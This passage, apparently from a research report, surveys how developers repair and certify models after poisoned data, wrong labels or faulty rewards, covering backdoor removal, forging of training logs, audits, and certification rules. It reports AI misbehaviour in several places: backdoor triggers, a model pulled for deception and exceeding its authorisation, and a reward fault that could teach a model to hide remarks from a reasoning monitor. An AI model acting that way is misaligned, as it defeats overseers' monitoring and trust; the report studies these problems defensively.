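3. Train on all the data, including the bad examples, to repair that damage. Every example uses all the original neurons and a random selection of the new ones, but the known bad examples all share one selection. NPO continues on the original neurons.
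4. Delete the new neurons.

The shared selection should come to carry the fault. Undiscovered bad examples use other selections, which overlap with it only by chance. In a test where the developer knew of half of the patched images, the original network assigned the attacker's label to 99% of patched images before the repair and about 10% afterwards, the rate for random guessing among ten classes.

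### Results by discovery rate and regularity

The share of corrupted images found matters less for patched images if the method can find where the network stores the rule. SSD restored accuracy on patched images when the developer had found only 10% of them. However, in experiments by Goel and colleagues, it lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 8.9 points on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of photographs, and by 3.3 points on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. In tests by Schoepf and Foster, accuracy fell by an average of 1.41% with Potion and 5.68% with SSD.

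SSD did not help when labels were swapped between two classes. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the sensitivity ratios, which were as high as 800 for a few parameters with the patched images but never reached 200 with the swapped labels. The confusion between the classes was probably spread across many parameters that the network also needed for other tasks. Retraining and further training worked better, and their results improved as the developer found more of the bad labels.

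Kodge and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 25% of the labels replaced at random. They gave the other methods samples of images known to be correctly or incorrectly labeled, while SAP selected its own trusted images from the training set.

| Repair | Correct examples supplied | Wrong examples supplied | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 79.5% |
| SSD | 5,000 | 1,000 | 79.5% |
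| SCRUB | 1,000 | 200 | 83.8% |
| Further training | 5,000 | 0 | 85.2% |
| SAP | 0 | 0 | 85.5% |
| Retraining on correct labels only | all | 0 | 92.5% |

SAP recovered slightly less than half of the lost accuracy. On CIFAR-100 it recovered about a quarter, raising accuracy from 54.8% to 58.7%, while clean retraining reached 71.0%. SAP gained less when the errors were more regular. When 25% of CIFAR-10 labels were at risk of confusion with a similar class, such as cat with dog, it raised accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 6.0 for random errors. On Clothing1M, a set of clothing pictures with naturally occurring label errors, the gain was 2.2 or 2.3 points, depending on the network. SAP needed 16 trial settings, compared with about 675 for SCRUB.

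Schoepf and colleagues tested methods on all three kinds of fault. They corrupted 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at a time and varied the discovery rate from 10% to 100%. The table shows results for a small ResNet-9 network, averaged over all the faults and discovery rates. Accuracy on the corrupted images is the share that the network labels correctly.

| Repair | Accuracy on corrupted images | Accuracy on clean test images |
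|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 89.9% |
| SCRUB | 47.1% | 90.7% |
| Potion | 49.4% | 53.1% |
| Retraining without the known bad images | 53.6% | 90.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 64.0% | 87.0% |
| NPO | 64.8% | 87.6% |
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% |

Potion's average is low because it severely damaged the network when the wrong labels were random. Gradient ascent beat retraining on average, but it also did poorly on the less regular faults. REM had no such sudden failures and used the same settings throughout, which matters to a developer who doesn't know what kind of fault the bad examples have.

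Redirection accounts for only part of REM's advantage. When Schoepf and colleagues replaced redirection with ordinary training on the remaining data and kept NPO running, accuracy on the corrupted images was still 77.3%. They measured this on the corrupted training images themselves, so it doesn't directly show how the repaired model classifies new images with the patch. Both networks in their experiments were ten-class image classifiers.

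### Finding the bad examples from one bad output

Most of these repairs need a list of bad examples, but a developer may only have seen the model make a strange mistake. *Delta-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from one such mistake. It estimates each training example's influence on the mistake, then changes the misclassified picture in several ways, pairing it with a random label and blurring, rotating or recolouring it. The influence of poisoned examples should fall sharply each time, because the changes break the link between the attacker's pattern and label. The influence of clean examples shows no consistent trend. The method flags an example if its influence drops by more than a set amount for nearly all of the changes.

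The experiments covered three attacks on each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. One used a patch and another a faint pattern across the whole picture. The third, Witches' Brew, alters training pictures imperceptibly but leaves their labels correct. Retraining without the flagged examples cut the attack's success rate below 5% in all six cases. The next best methods, including the ordinary influence formula with EK-FAC, achieved this in three.

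Many of the flagged examples were clean. For the faint pattern on CIFAR-10, the method found all 500 poisoned images, but only 13.3% of its flags were correct, so it also flagged about 3,300 clean images. Retraining without the flagged images still worked because losing 3,300 clean images out of 50,000 does little harm. Further training on the remaining data did about as well as retraining. SSD and SCRUB removed the attacks but lost more accuracy, since they also undid some of what the model had learned from the flagged clean images.

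Some poisoned examples matter more than others. For Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, the method found only 19.4% of the poisoned images, but removing the images it flagged reduced the attack's success to 0%, while removing the other 80.6% left it at 100%. Removing a random sample of the poisoned images could therefore give a very different result from removing the most influential ones. The CIFAR-10 attack still worked when the researchers started from a known poisoned training image instead of a misclassified test image.

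### When the developer knows all the poisoned data

Finding every bad example doesn't guarantee a successful repair. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight methods, giving each the complete list of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computation used for the original training. The attacks included some that lower overall accuracy, some that cause specific mistakes, and a harmless one that adds random noise, which leaves detectable traces in the model. No method removed the effects of every attack.

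A method that repairs the damage from one attack may not work against others. When 750 poisoned images lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 81.7%, further training raised it to 87.7%, close to the 89.2% of a retrained model. The same method generally failed against attacks designed to cause specific mistakes, even though overall accuracy remained competitive. A developer who checked only overall accuracy could wrongly conclude that the repair had worked.

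Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations for why the effect of poisoned data persists, which they tested on simpler models. First, poisoned examples moved the model much further than the same number of random clean examples did, so undoing their effect takes more steps than the budget allows. Second, the correction lay in a direction almost perpendicular to the gradient from clean data, so further training on clean data barely moves the model the right way.

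Later results are mixed. *MUBox* (2025), which also assumes the developer has identified the poisoned data, reports that how well unlearning works can vary significantly with the type and setting of the attack. Li, Li and colleagues found that further training worked almost as well as retraining, including against Witches' Brew, an attack Pawelczyk and colleagues had also used. Differences in the computation allowed, the step sizes and the strength of the attacks could all explain the disagreement. REM improves on earlier methods when the developer has identified only some of the poisoned data, but its tests don't include Witches' Brew.

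### Language models and faulty rewards

Few of these experiments involve language models. Pawelczyk and colleagues fine-tuned a 355-million-parameter GPT-2 to judge whether film reviews were positive. Retraining the last layers from scratch reduced the traces of random noise in a version that chose between two labels, but it did not remove the effect of a trigger word from a version that wrote its answer as text. Adding noise during further training gave the same pattern and lowered test accuracy on language models by about 10 points. Results from one small model on one task are weak evidence of how these methods would work on a commercial system.

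Specifying what the model should forget is also harder with text. Triantafillou and colleagues discuss a finding that gradient ascent and NPO can stop a model from writing a particular sentence while it still writes paraphrases with the same content, because the lost probability moves to other wordings. A repair must also restore the right answer. In the DATE-LM experiment, for instance, a model that no longer wrongly answers "Google" would still have to answer "Microsoft". Schoepf and colleagues cite work by Rezaei and colleagues showing that methods for erasing knowledge may fail to restore what a language model knew before the corruption.

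Some recent research is closer to what developers need. *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) covers unlearning when the list of data to forget is incomplete or rewritten, and *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) covers unlearning deception.

The experiments on SSD, SAP, REM and Delta-Influence all used supervised training, so they provide little evidence about repairing a model trained with a faulty reward. A developer could fix the reward code and continue reinforcement learning from the finished model. This should reduce a behaviour that the corrected reward penalises, such as flattery, provided the model still sometimes replies without it.

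Further training with a corrected reward may not reverse a change that the reward does not measure. Suppose a fault let the reward code see a model's reasoning and penalise a certain kind of remark there. The share of replies containing such remarks fell from 10% to 0.1%. The repaired code ignores the reasoning, so further training would give the model no incentive to make the remarks again and would leave the damage in place. To bring them back, the developer would need to train on examples that contain them, perhaps generated by a checkpoint saved before the fault.

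### Why a repair is a poor measure of the damage

Comparing a model before and after a repair underestimates the effect of bad data if the repair is incomplete. In tests by Kodge and colleagues on random wrong labels, retraining on correct labels raised accuracy by 13.0 points, whereas SAP raised it by 6.0, further training by 5.7, SCRUB by 4.3 and SSD by 0.0.

The before-and-after difference can also overstate the fault's effect. In the earlier invented example, a model misbehaves in 9% of tests and its clean counterparts average 6%, so the best estimate is that the fault added 3 points. If the developer uses unlearning to remove the behaviour as thoroughly as possible and the rate falls to 1%, the before-and-after difference is 8 points, but clean training would also have produced 5 of those points. Triantafillou and colleagues describe this as the difference between unlearning and untraining,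 and the gap grows as more of the behaviour comes from good data.

Side effects of removal can make bad data appear to have helped the model. When SSD removed the patch, it lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures by 8.9 points. Taken as a measure of the fault, that would mean the poisoned images had improved the model by the same amount. The size of the change also depends on the developer's settings. Potion and the removal step of REM stop when accuracy on the known bad examples falls below a threshold the developer chose, so a lower threshold changes the model more even though the fault is the same.

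Running the same repair on an equal number of randomly chosen clean examples would show how much of the change comes from the procedure itself, but not how much of the fault remains.

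## Checking and proving that the influence is gone

A developer can support the claim that a repair worked by proving mathematically that the procedure produces models much like those retrained without the removed data, or by testing the repaired model for traces of that data. Proofs exist mainly for small or specially prepared models, so most developers have to rely on tests.

### The epsilon-delta guarantee

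Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, adapted their guarantee from differential privacy, which limits how much a published result can reveal about any one record. Retraining and repair can each produce a range of models, and the guarantee requires the two ranges to be nearly the same. Let T be any property a model may or may not have, such as labelling most patched pictures "aeroplane". Then:

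P(repaired model has T) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model has T) + δ

P(retrained model has T) ≤ e^ε × P(repaired model has T) + δ

The retrained model is trained from scratch without the removed data. ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ is a small extra allowance.

Suppose ε is 0.1, δ is 0.00001 and 2% of retrained models would have some property. Since e^0.1 is about 1.105, the first inequality gives the repaired model at most a 0.02 × 1.105 + 0.00001 chance of having it, or about 2.2%. The second gives at least (0.02 − 0.00001)/1.105, or about 1.8%. The guarantee weakens quickly as ε grows:

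| ε | Lowest possible chance after repair | Highest possible chance after repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| 1 | 0.74% | 5.4% |
| 5 | 0.013% | 99.3% |

δ hardly matters here, but it does for rare outcomes. A property that no retrained model would have could still appear after the repair with a probability of 0.001%.

The guarantee also limits average behaviour. If clean counterparts misbehave in 6% of tests on average, repaired models with ε = 0.1 must average between 5.4% and 6.6%. But the developer has only one repaired model, and the guarantee allows it to misbehave in 12% of tests, as one of the five clean reruns did in the earlier invented example.

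Definitions differ on what the repaired model must resemble. For wrong labels, the natural comparison is a model trained on corrected data, and *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* states the two inequalities in a form that allows it. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, accept any reference procedure that never uses the removed data, so replacing the model with an untrained random network would meet their definition perfectly. A certificate under this definition shows that the removed data has no influence left, but not that the model behaves like one trained on clean data.

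### Which models can have a certificate

Guo and colleagues proved the guarantee for linear models trained with a convex loss (one with no separate low points) and a penalty on large parameters. They correct the model with a single Newton step on the remaining data, the same step that gave the exact clean mean for the 100 numbers. In least-squares regression this step is always exact, so ε and δ are both zero.

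In logistic regression, the step stops slightly short of the lowest point, and the small slope left there can reveal something about the removed example. To hide that slope, Guo and colleagues add a random term to the loss during the original training. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, their formula requires noise with a standard deviation about 49 times the limit on the leftover slope. That limit grows in proportion to the number of examples removed one after another, so 1,000 removals need 1,000 times as much noise as one. A developer who trained without the noise can't use this proof.

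*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes a form of sharded training called SISA, in which the developer splits the data into separate shards, trains a network on each and combines their answers. To remove an example, the developer retrains only the network that saw it. The result is exactly what training without the example would give, and no noise is needed. This works better for single deletions than for faults that affect many examples. With 20 shards, removing one example means repeating a twentieth of the training. If a fault affected 100 examples scattered at random, the chance that a given shard has none of them is 0.95^100, or 0.6%, so the developer would probably have to retrain all 20 networks. Grouping the data by supplier might confine a fault to one shard, but the developer has to do this before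 training.

Differentially private training adds noise to every step, so that any one example barely changes which models training is likely to produce. Guo and colleagues point out that such a model already meets the guarantee for a single example without any repair, but most of these models lose a lot of accuracy. The protection weakens for groups, because ε can grow in proportion to the number of examples. An ε of 0.1 for one example can become 50 for 500, which guarantees almost nothing. *Forget Unlearning* (Chourasia and Shah, 2023) uses noisy gradient descent to remove records, and argues that protecting the deleted records requires protecting the remaining ones too.

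Some newer methods can start from an ordinary trained model. Noisy fine-tuning, by Koloskova and colleagues, keeps the parameters within a fixed distance of zero and takes noisy training steps on the remaining data. After enough steps, models that started from different parameters become hard to tell apart, so what the original model learned from the removed data hardly matters. The developer then continues with ordinary fine-tuning. The proof does not need a convex loss, but the noise also erases what the model learned from good data. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) describes a way to reduce this damage by adding noise to one block of parameters at a time.

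*SoK* (2026), an overview of the field, lists other certificates for non-convex losses, including some based on approximate Newton steps. Much of the recent theory still concerns simpler models. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) gives linear models such as logistic regression as an example that meets all its assumptions. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) adapts the amount of noise to the example removed, but for noisy training it has a full proof only for ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large parameters. Its experiments train a final linear layer on top of a frozen network. The proof wouldn't cover the frozen network if that network had been trained on the corrupted data.

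A developer who finds a fault in a large language model can therefore rarely obtain a useful certificate. The developer normally trained one network on all the data, without splitting the data into shards or adding enough noise, and adding the noise now could destroy much of what the model has learned. If the fault was in the rewards used for reinforcement learning, even a valid certificate would show only that the repaired model is close to one retrained on the remaining recorded data, not to one retrained on newly collected data.

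### The same weights from different data

Thudi and colleagues argue that nobody can prove removal by inspecting a model's weights. Their argument has three premises:

- Under the usual definition of approximate unlearning, a model has unlearned some data if training without that data could have produced its parameters.
- A training step depends only on the average gradient of a batch, and different batches can have almost the same average.
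- Anyone who checks a training log must tolerate small errors, because repeating a computation on other hardware gives slightly different numbers.

Suppose a developer trains a model with one parameter θ and a loss of ½(θ − x)² on a batch containing 0 and an erroneous 10. The average gradient is θ − 5. A batch of 4 and 6 has the same average gradient, so it produces the same step. The developer could replace 10 and 0 with 4 and 6 in the log, and every saved checkpoint would still match. By the usual definition, the model has unlearned the 10 even though its parameters haven't changed.

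Thudi and colleagues use "forging" to mean replacing a training batch that contains unwanted data with one that doesn't but changes the model's parameters in nearly the same way. They tested it on a small network that classified handwritten digits. They drew random batches without the unwanted image and kept the one whose training step came closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 images, the new parameters differed from the recorded ones by about 10⁻⁶. The difference stayed below 10⁻⁴ even when they drew replacements from only 1,000 images. They also proved that forging becomes almost certain to succeed as batches grow, if the developer can keep collecting data.

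Thudi and colleagues argue that forgery could also satisfy an epsilon-delta guarantee, which concerns the whole range of models a procedure produces. A single forged log wouldn't be enough, but a developer could choose how often each replacement batch appears so that the range of checkpoints matches too. The researchers conclude that a claim of removal must concern the procedure, and that someone outside the company must be able to check that the developer followed it. The same applies to certified methods, because epsilon describes a procedure and an auditor can't determine it from the weights.

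Later papers dispute how practical forging is. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured the ordinary errors from repeating training steps on several types of network. The errors from forging were often several orders of magnitude larger, so a checker with a suitable tolerance would detect them. The paper also reports an argument by Baluta and colleagues that a checker with the original hardware and software should accept no error, a standard existing attacks can't meet. Baluta's *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* presents a test for whether any other training example could have produced a given step.

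Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) prove in *The Measure of Deception* that, under certain assumptions, data that imitates a given gradient very closely is extremely rare. They argue that a forger would need unusual data, which an auditor could detect with statistical tests. A forger could still search for such data, so the defence depends on the auditor running the tests.

These replies weaken the attack more than they weaken the conclusion. They use records of the training steps to check the procedure, as Thudi and colleagues recommend, and none shows how to establish removal from the final weights alone. *zkUnlearner* (2025) goes further, with a cryptographic proof that lets an outsider check the unlearning computation without seeing the data, and it includes defences against two published forging methods. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) calls comparison with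 a retrained model generally not auditable and instead tests whether the model's outputs are statistically independent of the removed information. A developer can run that test on a finished model, but only after identifying the information.

Thudi and colleagues extend their argument to attribution, saying that blaming a failure on particular data is ill-defined when forging is possible. This seems too strong for a developer who knows what the model trained on. The weights may be consistent with several training histories, but the developer can still ask what a specific change to the actual history would have done.

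### Comparison with a retrained model

Without a proof, the most direct test is to compare the repaired model with one trained without the bad data. *Not Every Subject Should Stay* (2026) does this for a system that judges people's engagement from video, where some labels are unreliable. Comparing against the retrained model shows both whether the removed people's clips were harmful and whether the repair matched retraining. Poor performance on the removed clips shows neither, since any damaging update can cause it.

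The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) calls this comparison computationally infeasible for modern language models, so researchers usually make it on small ones. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught made-up facts to nine language models of about 360 million to 1.7 billion parameters. They used several seeds, which gave 45 cases. In each case they trained a reference model on the same material without the facts to be forgotten. They then used various methods to produce 820 repaired models.

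Repaired models often matched the reference on the wordings used in training but still retained the facts in other wordings. Models that the usual comparison rated adequate gave the facts they were meant to forget a log-probability 2.82 higher, on average, than a model that had never learned them would, which is a factor of about 17 in probability. A developer who tests only the examples in the bad data could likewise conclude wrongly that their influence is gone.

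They also had to correct a test that no model could fail. It compared each model's scores on 4 forgotten facts with its scores on 4 facts it had never learned, using only the order of the scores. Its smallest possible p-value was 1 in 70, but rejecting any of 20 candidate repairs at an overall error rate of 5% requires a p-value of 1 in 400 or less, so all 820 models passed. With 16 never-learned facts, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 4,845, and 498 models failed. Of the 322 that passed, only 28% differed from the never-learned level by no more than retrained models differ from one another.

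Thresholds can also be too strict. Yang and Yeung tried a fixed standard that required both successful forgetting and little damage to other knowledge. The retrained reference model met it in only 1 of 45 cases. When they instead based the thresholds on the reference model's results and the variation between retraining runs, the procedure approved a repair in 15 cases and none in the other 30. A developer without a retrained model has no obvious way to set such thresholds.

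Passing also depends on which outputs the tests cover. When Yang and Yeung subtracted 10 from the raw scores of the answers a model was meant to forget, the model passed every test of its outputs in 12 of 45 cases, though its parameters still held the facts. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) looks for such remnants in a model's internal states. On Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, its score was nearly zero for a model trained on all of the data in question. For a model trained on all but a tenth of it, the score was about 0.15 at the two smaller sizes and 0.10 at the largest. But calculating the score requires a model trained without the data, and the developer of a very large model doesn't have one.

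### Membership tests

A membership test checks whether someone with access only to the repaired model can tell the removed examples from examples that were never used in training. Sarmasarkar and colleagues used such a test to compute a lower bound on ε. For a small image network trained on CIFAR-100, they set aside 4,500 images and included a random half of them in each training run. They then unlearned that half and had an automatic auditor guess which images had been in the run. The auditor first learned from 50 practice runs how the model's confidence differs between the two groups, then made 3,000 guesses in each of 10 new runs. If removal were perfect, about 1,500 guesses would be right in each run, and reliably exceeding that number shows that ε is above some value.

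| Repair | Lower bound on ε (CIFAR-100) |
|---|---|
| Noisy fine-tuning, certified | about 0 |
| Gradient ascent, then further training | 79.5 |
| Further training on the remaining data | 81.5 |
| Newton-style correction, with a proof for convex losses only | 142.5 |

The last method's proof doesn't apply to a neural network, and the audit shows that its guarantee fails there. The bounds can be this large because the audit adds up evidence over thousands of images. The bounds also depend on the data. On a small model trained on Shakespeare's plays, gradient ascent gave a bound of only 0.17, compared with 16.06 for further training.

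The near-zero result for noisy fine-tuning is weaker evidence of removal than it looks. For certified methods, the auditor had to identify six batches of 750 images instead of single images. Sarmasarkar and colleagues chose large batches because certified methods limit how much any one batch reveals. By the paper's formula, even a perfect score over 100 runs would have given a bound of only about 3. On two simple convex problems, audits of methods certified at ε = 100 gave bounds of at most 2.3 and 11.1. A low bound can therefore mean either that the removal worked or that the audit was too weak to detect what remained. Two of the researchers also helped develop noisy fine-tuning.

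A membership test may be the wrong way to check whether the influence of corrupted data is gone. If a developer corrects the labels on 500 photographs and retrains, the new model has still been trained on the photographs, and a test may detect this although nothing is wrong. A test may also fail to identify any of a model's training examples even though the model still follows a rule it learned from them.

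### Relearning tests

In a relearning test, the developer briefly trains the repaired model on the bad examples and measures how quickly the unwanted behaviour returns. If it returns much faster than a clean model learns it, the repair probably suppressed the behaviour without removing it.

Suppose a clean classifier needs 40 training steps on patched pictures before it calls half of them "aeroplane", and the repaired classifier needs 5. That gap would be strong evidence of a remnant, but a result of 33 steps would not. Step counts varied a lot between runs in *SimHack*, so the developer needs several seeds for each model. A repair that damaged the network might make it learn everything more slowly, which could hide a remnant. The developer can check for this by teaching both models a new, unrelated rule and comparing how quickly they learn it.

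*Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (2026) describes a test for language models that uses TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. The test briefly retrains the repaired model on half of the authors it was supposed to forget. If knowledge of the other half also returns, the retraining can't have supplied it. The paper also shows that the outcome of a repair depends heavily on its settings. With a step size of 0.00001, the established methods left the model knowing more about the invented authors than a model trained without them would. At 0.00002 and above, most of the methods removed too much. A developer without a retrained model for comparison would struggle to tell which had happened.

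Yang and Yeung used relearning differently, retraining repaired models on the forgotten facts to check whether the models' other behaviour returned to that of the original. Even the original model, given the same extra training, failed the fixed threshold in 31 of 45 cases, because the training itself changed its behaviour. A good repair can therefore fail a relearning test that has no clean model as a control.

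Passing a relearning test shows only that the behaviour did not return with those examples and that amount of training. Other examples or a longer run might still bring it back.

### Bad data that nobody found

The epsilon-delta guarantee covers only the data that the developer asked to remove. In the earlier case of a developer who finds 10 of 500 patched images, retraining without those 10 satisfies the guarantee with ε and δ both zero, but the new model still learns the rule from the other 490.

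An approximate repair would do no better. If 99% of models retrained without the 10 images still followed the rule, then a repair certified at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001 would have at most about a 1.1% chance of removing the fault. A membership test on the 10 known images could also give a clean result while the fault remained, since it would detect only traces of those images.

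## When an unanswerable comparison should block certification

Even after estimates, reruns and repairs, a developer may not know how much a fault changed a model. Whether that should block certification depends partly on why. More evidence might settle the question, the surviving records might not be enough to settle it, or the question might have no single answer.

### Three reasons for not knowing

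Sometimes the evidence is only weak, as it was for the developer with one faulty model and five clean reruns. The average effect had a definite value in that case, and more runs of each kind could have made the estimate more precise.

In other cases, as in Rege's proof, the effect is not identified, and neither further analysis of the records nor repeating the original run can determine it. Training a corrected model in the same environment might, because it would show how the environment reacts to that model, which the old logs don't record. This is no longer possible if the environment has changed, for instance because the users whose conversations supplied the training prompts now ask for other things.

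The counterfactual may also be indeterminate, meaning it has no single answer even given all the facts. Clean reruns can differ from one another, and more reruns measure the spread more precisely but don't remove it. Reasonable specifications of the counterfactual can also disagree, as Li and colleagues found even with nearly exact calculations.

| Reason for not knowing | Example | Do more runs of the same kind help? | Does a new kind of experiment help? |
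|---|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence | One faulty model and five clean reruns | Yes | Often |
| Effect not identified | Users reacted to the model in ways nobody logged | No | Only if the environment still exists |
| Clean reruns differ | Misbehaviour rates from 2% to 12% | They measure the spread but don't remove it | No |
| Specifications disagree | Deleting bad episodes gives one effect, correcting them another | No | No |

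A real case can involve several of these at once. Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether its training error had significantly affected Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning. More experiments might have narrowed that uncertainty, but some of it could have remained no matter how many were run.

### "Would" and "might"

Philosophers have long disagreed about what makes a counterfactual claim about the past true. Suppose a developer says that without the fault, this model would have misbehaved in at most 5% of tests. In the earlier invented example, three of the five clean reruns stayed within that limit and two exceeded it.

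Robert Stalnaker judged such a claim by the one situation without the fault that is most like the actual one. In that situation the model either stays within 5% or exceeds it, so either "it would have" or "it would not have" must be true. If nothing settles which situation is most similar, it is indeterminate which of the two is true, but "it would or it would not" still holds. David Lewis allowed several situations to tie for most similar, and counted the claim as true only if the outcome occurs in all of them. If the five reruns tie, then "it would have stayed within 5%" and "it would have exceeded 5%" are both false, and the model might have done either.

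Alan Hájek argues that most counterfactuals are false. If nobody tossed a fair coin, it is false that it would have landed heads if tossed, because it might have landed tails. He extends this to everyday claims such as "the glass would have fallen if dropped". The glass would almost certainly have fallen, but physics leaves a minute chance that it would not, so the claim is false. Critics can reply that a freak event makes a situation less like the actual one, so we can ignore it when judging the claim. This reply does not help the developer, because two of the five clean models exceeded 5% and neither result was a freak event.

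The developer can avoid the dispute by stating a probability. "Clean training would have had about a 60% chance of producing a model within 5%" can be true even if nothing determines which model it would have produced. But an estimate of 60% from only five reruns has a 95% interval of about 15% to 95%, so the certificate would need more reruns to be useful.

### Requiring every reasonable specification to agree

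The strictest treatment of disagreement between specifications is to certify only if the limit holds under all the reasonable ones. The argument for it has three premises:

1. The effect of a fault has a definite size only after someone chooses a specification.
2. Several specifications can be reasonable, and no fact about the model makes one of them correct.
3. A certificate should not depend on which reasonable specification the developer happened to choose.

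A developer who accepts all three has to check every reasonable specification. This also works when the counterfactual is indeterminate. If the effect is below the limit under every way of making the open choices, the developer can certify that it is below the limit without making them, much as Stalnaker could accept "it would or it would not" without saying which.

The most serious objection is that this rule would block every model. Any large training run includes wrong labels and imperfect rewards, and for each of them a critic can keep proposing specifications until one exceeds the limit. Retraining wouldn't help, because the new run would have its own errors. The rule also penalises developers who look for faults. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI discovered that its graders had seen models' reasoning by building a system to detect this and scanning earlier training runs with it.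 A company that never built such a system would have had no known fault to account for.

A workable version of the rule has to limit what it covers. The developer or auditor could list the specifications before calculating any effects, and apply the rule only to faults above a stated size or to faults that damage evidence used elsewhere in the safety assessment. The second condition matters because a tiny share of bad data can have a large effect, as the poisoning experiments showed. These limits would leave the incentive not to look for faults, so the certificate would also have to require a search and describe how thorough it was.

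### Averaging over clean reruns

Another rule is to certify the model if the fault's average effect, over many training runs with and without it, is within the limit. This rule assumes that training on clean data could produce a range of models, that the fault does not cause the chance differences between runs, and that a developer who retrained would face the same random variation again. Under these assumptions, it is fairer to judge the fault by its average effect than by one unlucky result.

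People use one model, and a small average effect across training runs can hide a rare large one. Suppose a fault lowers the misbehaviour rate by 0.5 points in 19 runs out of 20 and raises it by 15 points in the other. The average rise is (15 − 19 × 0.5)/20, or about 0.3 points, well within a limit of 1 point. The developer would therefore also need to test the actual model and consider how the fault affects the spread between runs.

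The rule also requires experiments that many developers can't afford to run. Redwood Research reports that OpenAI reran training for GPT-5.4 Instant, one of the models whose graders had seen its reasoning, and found no change in its monitorability score, which measures how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning. OpenAI did not rerun training for GPT-5.4 Thinking and relied instead on other evidence, including that the score stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. A result for one model supports a conclusion about another only if the fault affected both similarly.

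### Certifying a worst-case bound

A developer who can't find the size of an effect may still be able to find the largest value it could have. A worst-case rule allows certification only if that value is within the limit. The argument for this rule is that people rely on a certificate as a promise that the effect does not exceed the limit, and nobody can honestly make that promise if the records are also consistent with a larger effect. Unlike a rule based on averages, a worst-case rule can be applied when the effect is not identified.

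Even without assumptions about training, we know a fault can't have raised a model's misbehaviour rate by more than the rate itself, because the clean counterpart's rate can't be negative. If the model misbehaves in 0.8% of cases, the fault added at most 0.8 percentage points. So a low enough measured rate can support a causal certificate by itself, though only for the behaviour and situations that the tests cover.

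Narrower bounds need assumptions. Rege proposes letting the corrected model generate its own data for a limited number of rounds after the altered event, then drawing later data as the original run would have. The remaining error in a round is at most the product of four quantities:

- how far the event can move the model's parameters
- how much of that movement survives until the round
- how strongly the data in that round react to the parameters
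- how much the final result can depend on those data.

The developer adds up these products for the rounds after the limited period to get a bound, and extends the period until the bound is small enough. Suppose the product is 0.5 points in the first round after the event, and each later update preserves 90% of the movement. Over a long run, the bound is 5 points without recollection, 1.7 points after 10 rounds of recollection and 0.6 points after 20. If each update instead preserves all of the movement and 1,000 rounds remain, the bound is 500 points without recollection and still 490 after 20 rounds of it. A developer would struggle to establish these quantities for a large language model, and the result covers only a small change to one event.

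The main objection to worst-case rules is that the bound is often too wide to use without assumptions, and with them the certificate is only as good as the assumptions. Even a measured bound may be too weak, as Redwood Research found when it considered how much training had been influenced by OpenAI's graders.

The worst case also depends on how far an outsider trusts the developer. Redwood Research's reviewer found OpenAI's analysis very reasonable if we assume that the evidence OpenAI mentioned but didn't publish supports the company, somewhat less reasonable if we ignore that evidence, and not at all convincing if we assume that OpenAI reported selectively to make its model look good. A certificate for a sceptical public therefore needs more disclosure than one for the company's own managers.

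### Certifying only what the model does now

A developer can also drop the comparison and certify only the model's measured behaviour. The argument is that users are affected by what the model does, whatever caused it, and the developer can test this without knowing how a model trained on clean data would behave. If the tests cover the situations that matter and the results are acceptable, how the corrupted data changed the model is only of historical interest.

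In September 2026, OpenAI blocked the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on this kind of evidence. The model did worse than its predecessor on tests of deception and of staying within its authorisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report recounted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI could decide against releasing it without knowing which part of training was responsible.

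Passing such tests is weaker evidence than failing them. The tests may miss the situations where the fault matters, such as pictures containing an attacker's patch, and the fault may have made the tests unreliable. For example, if training taught a model to leave certain remarks out of its written reasoning, a monitor that reads the reasoning could find nothing wrong because those remarks are missing.

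Redwood Research distinguishes between detecting harmful actions and detecting misaligned goals. Even if OpenAI's fault had taught a model not to mention misaligned goals, the model's reasoning would probably still reveal a harmful action as it carried one out. Monitoring could therefore still help stop harmful actions even though the developer had lost evidence that the model had bad goals. A certificate covering only the monitor's performance on harmful actions would not reflect that loss.

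Even a certificate limited to present behaviour needs some account of what the fault could have done. The developer has to choose tests based on the fault, for example tests of the affected tasks, unrelated tasks, and any safety measure that relies on data the fault touched. If the developer can't think of a test that would reveal the most serious plausible effect, good results on other tests don't justify dropping the question of what the fault caused.

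### One model under the four rules

Suppose a fault in reward code encouraged a model to take unauthorised actions, and the developer may certify the model only if the fault raised the rate of these actions by no more than one percentage point. The model takes them in 3% of 10,000 tests. The developer has complete logs and has replayed the training without the bad episodes, which shows that the fault raised the rate by 0.2 points. Replaying it with corrected rewards instead shows a rise of 0.6 points. The second figure is larger because the corrected rewards penalise unauthorised actions, whereas deleting the episodes only removes the encouragement.

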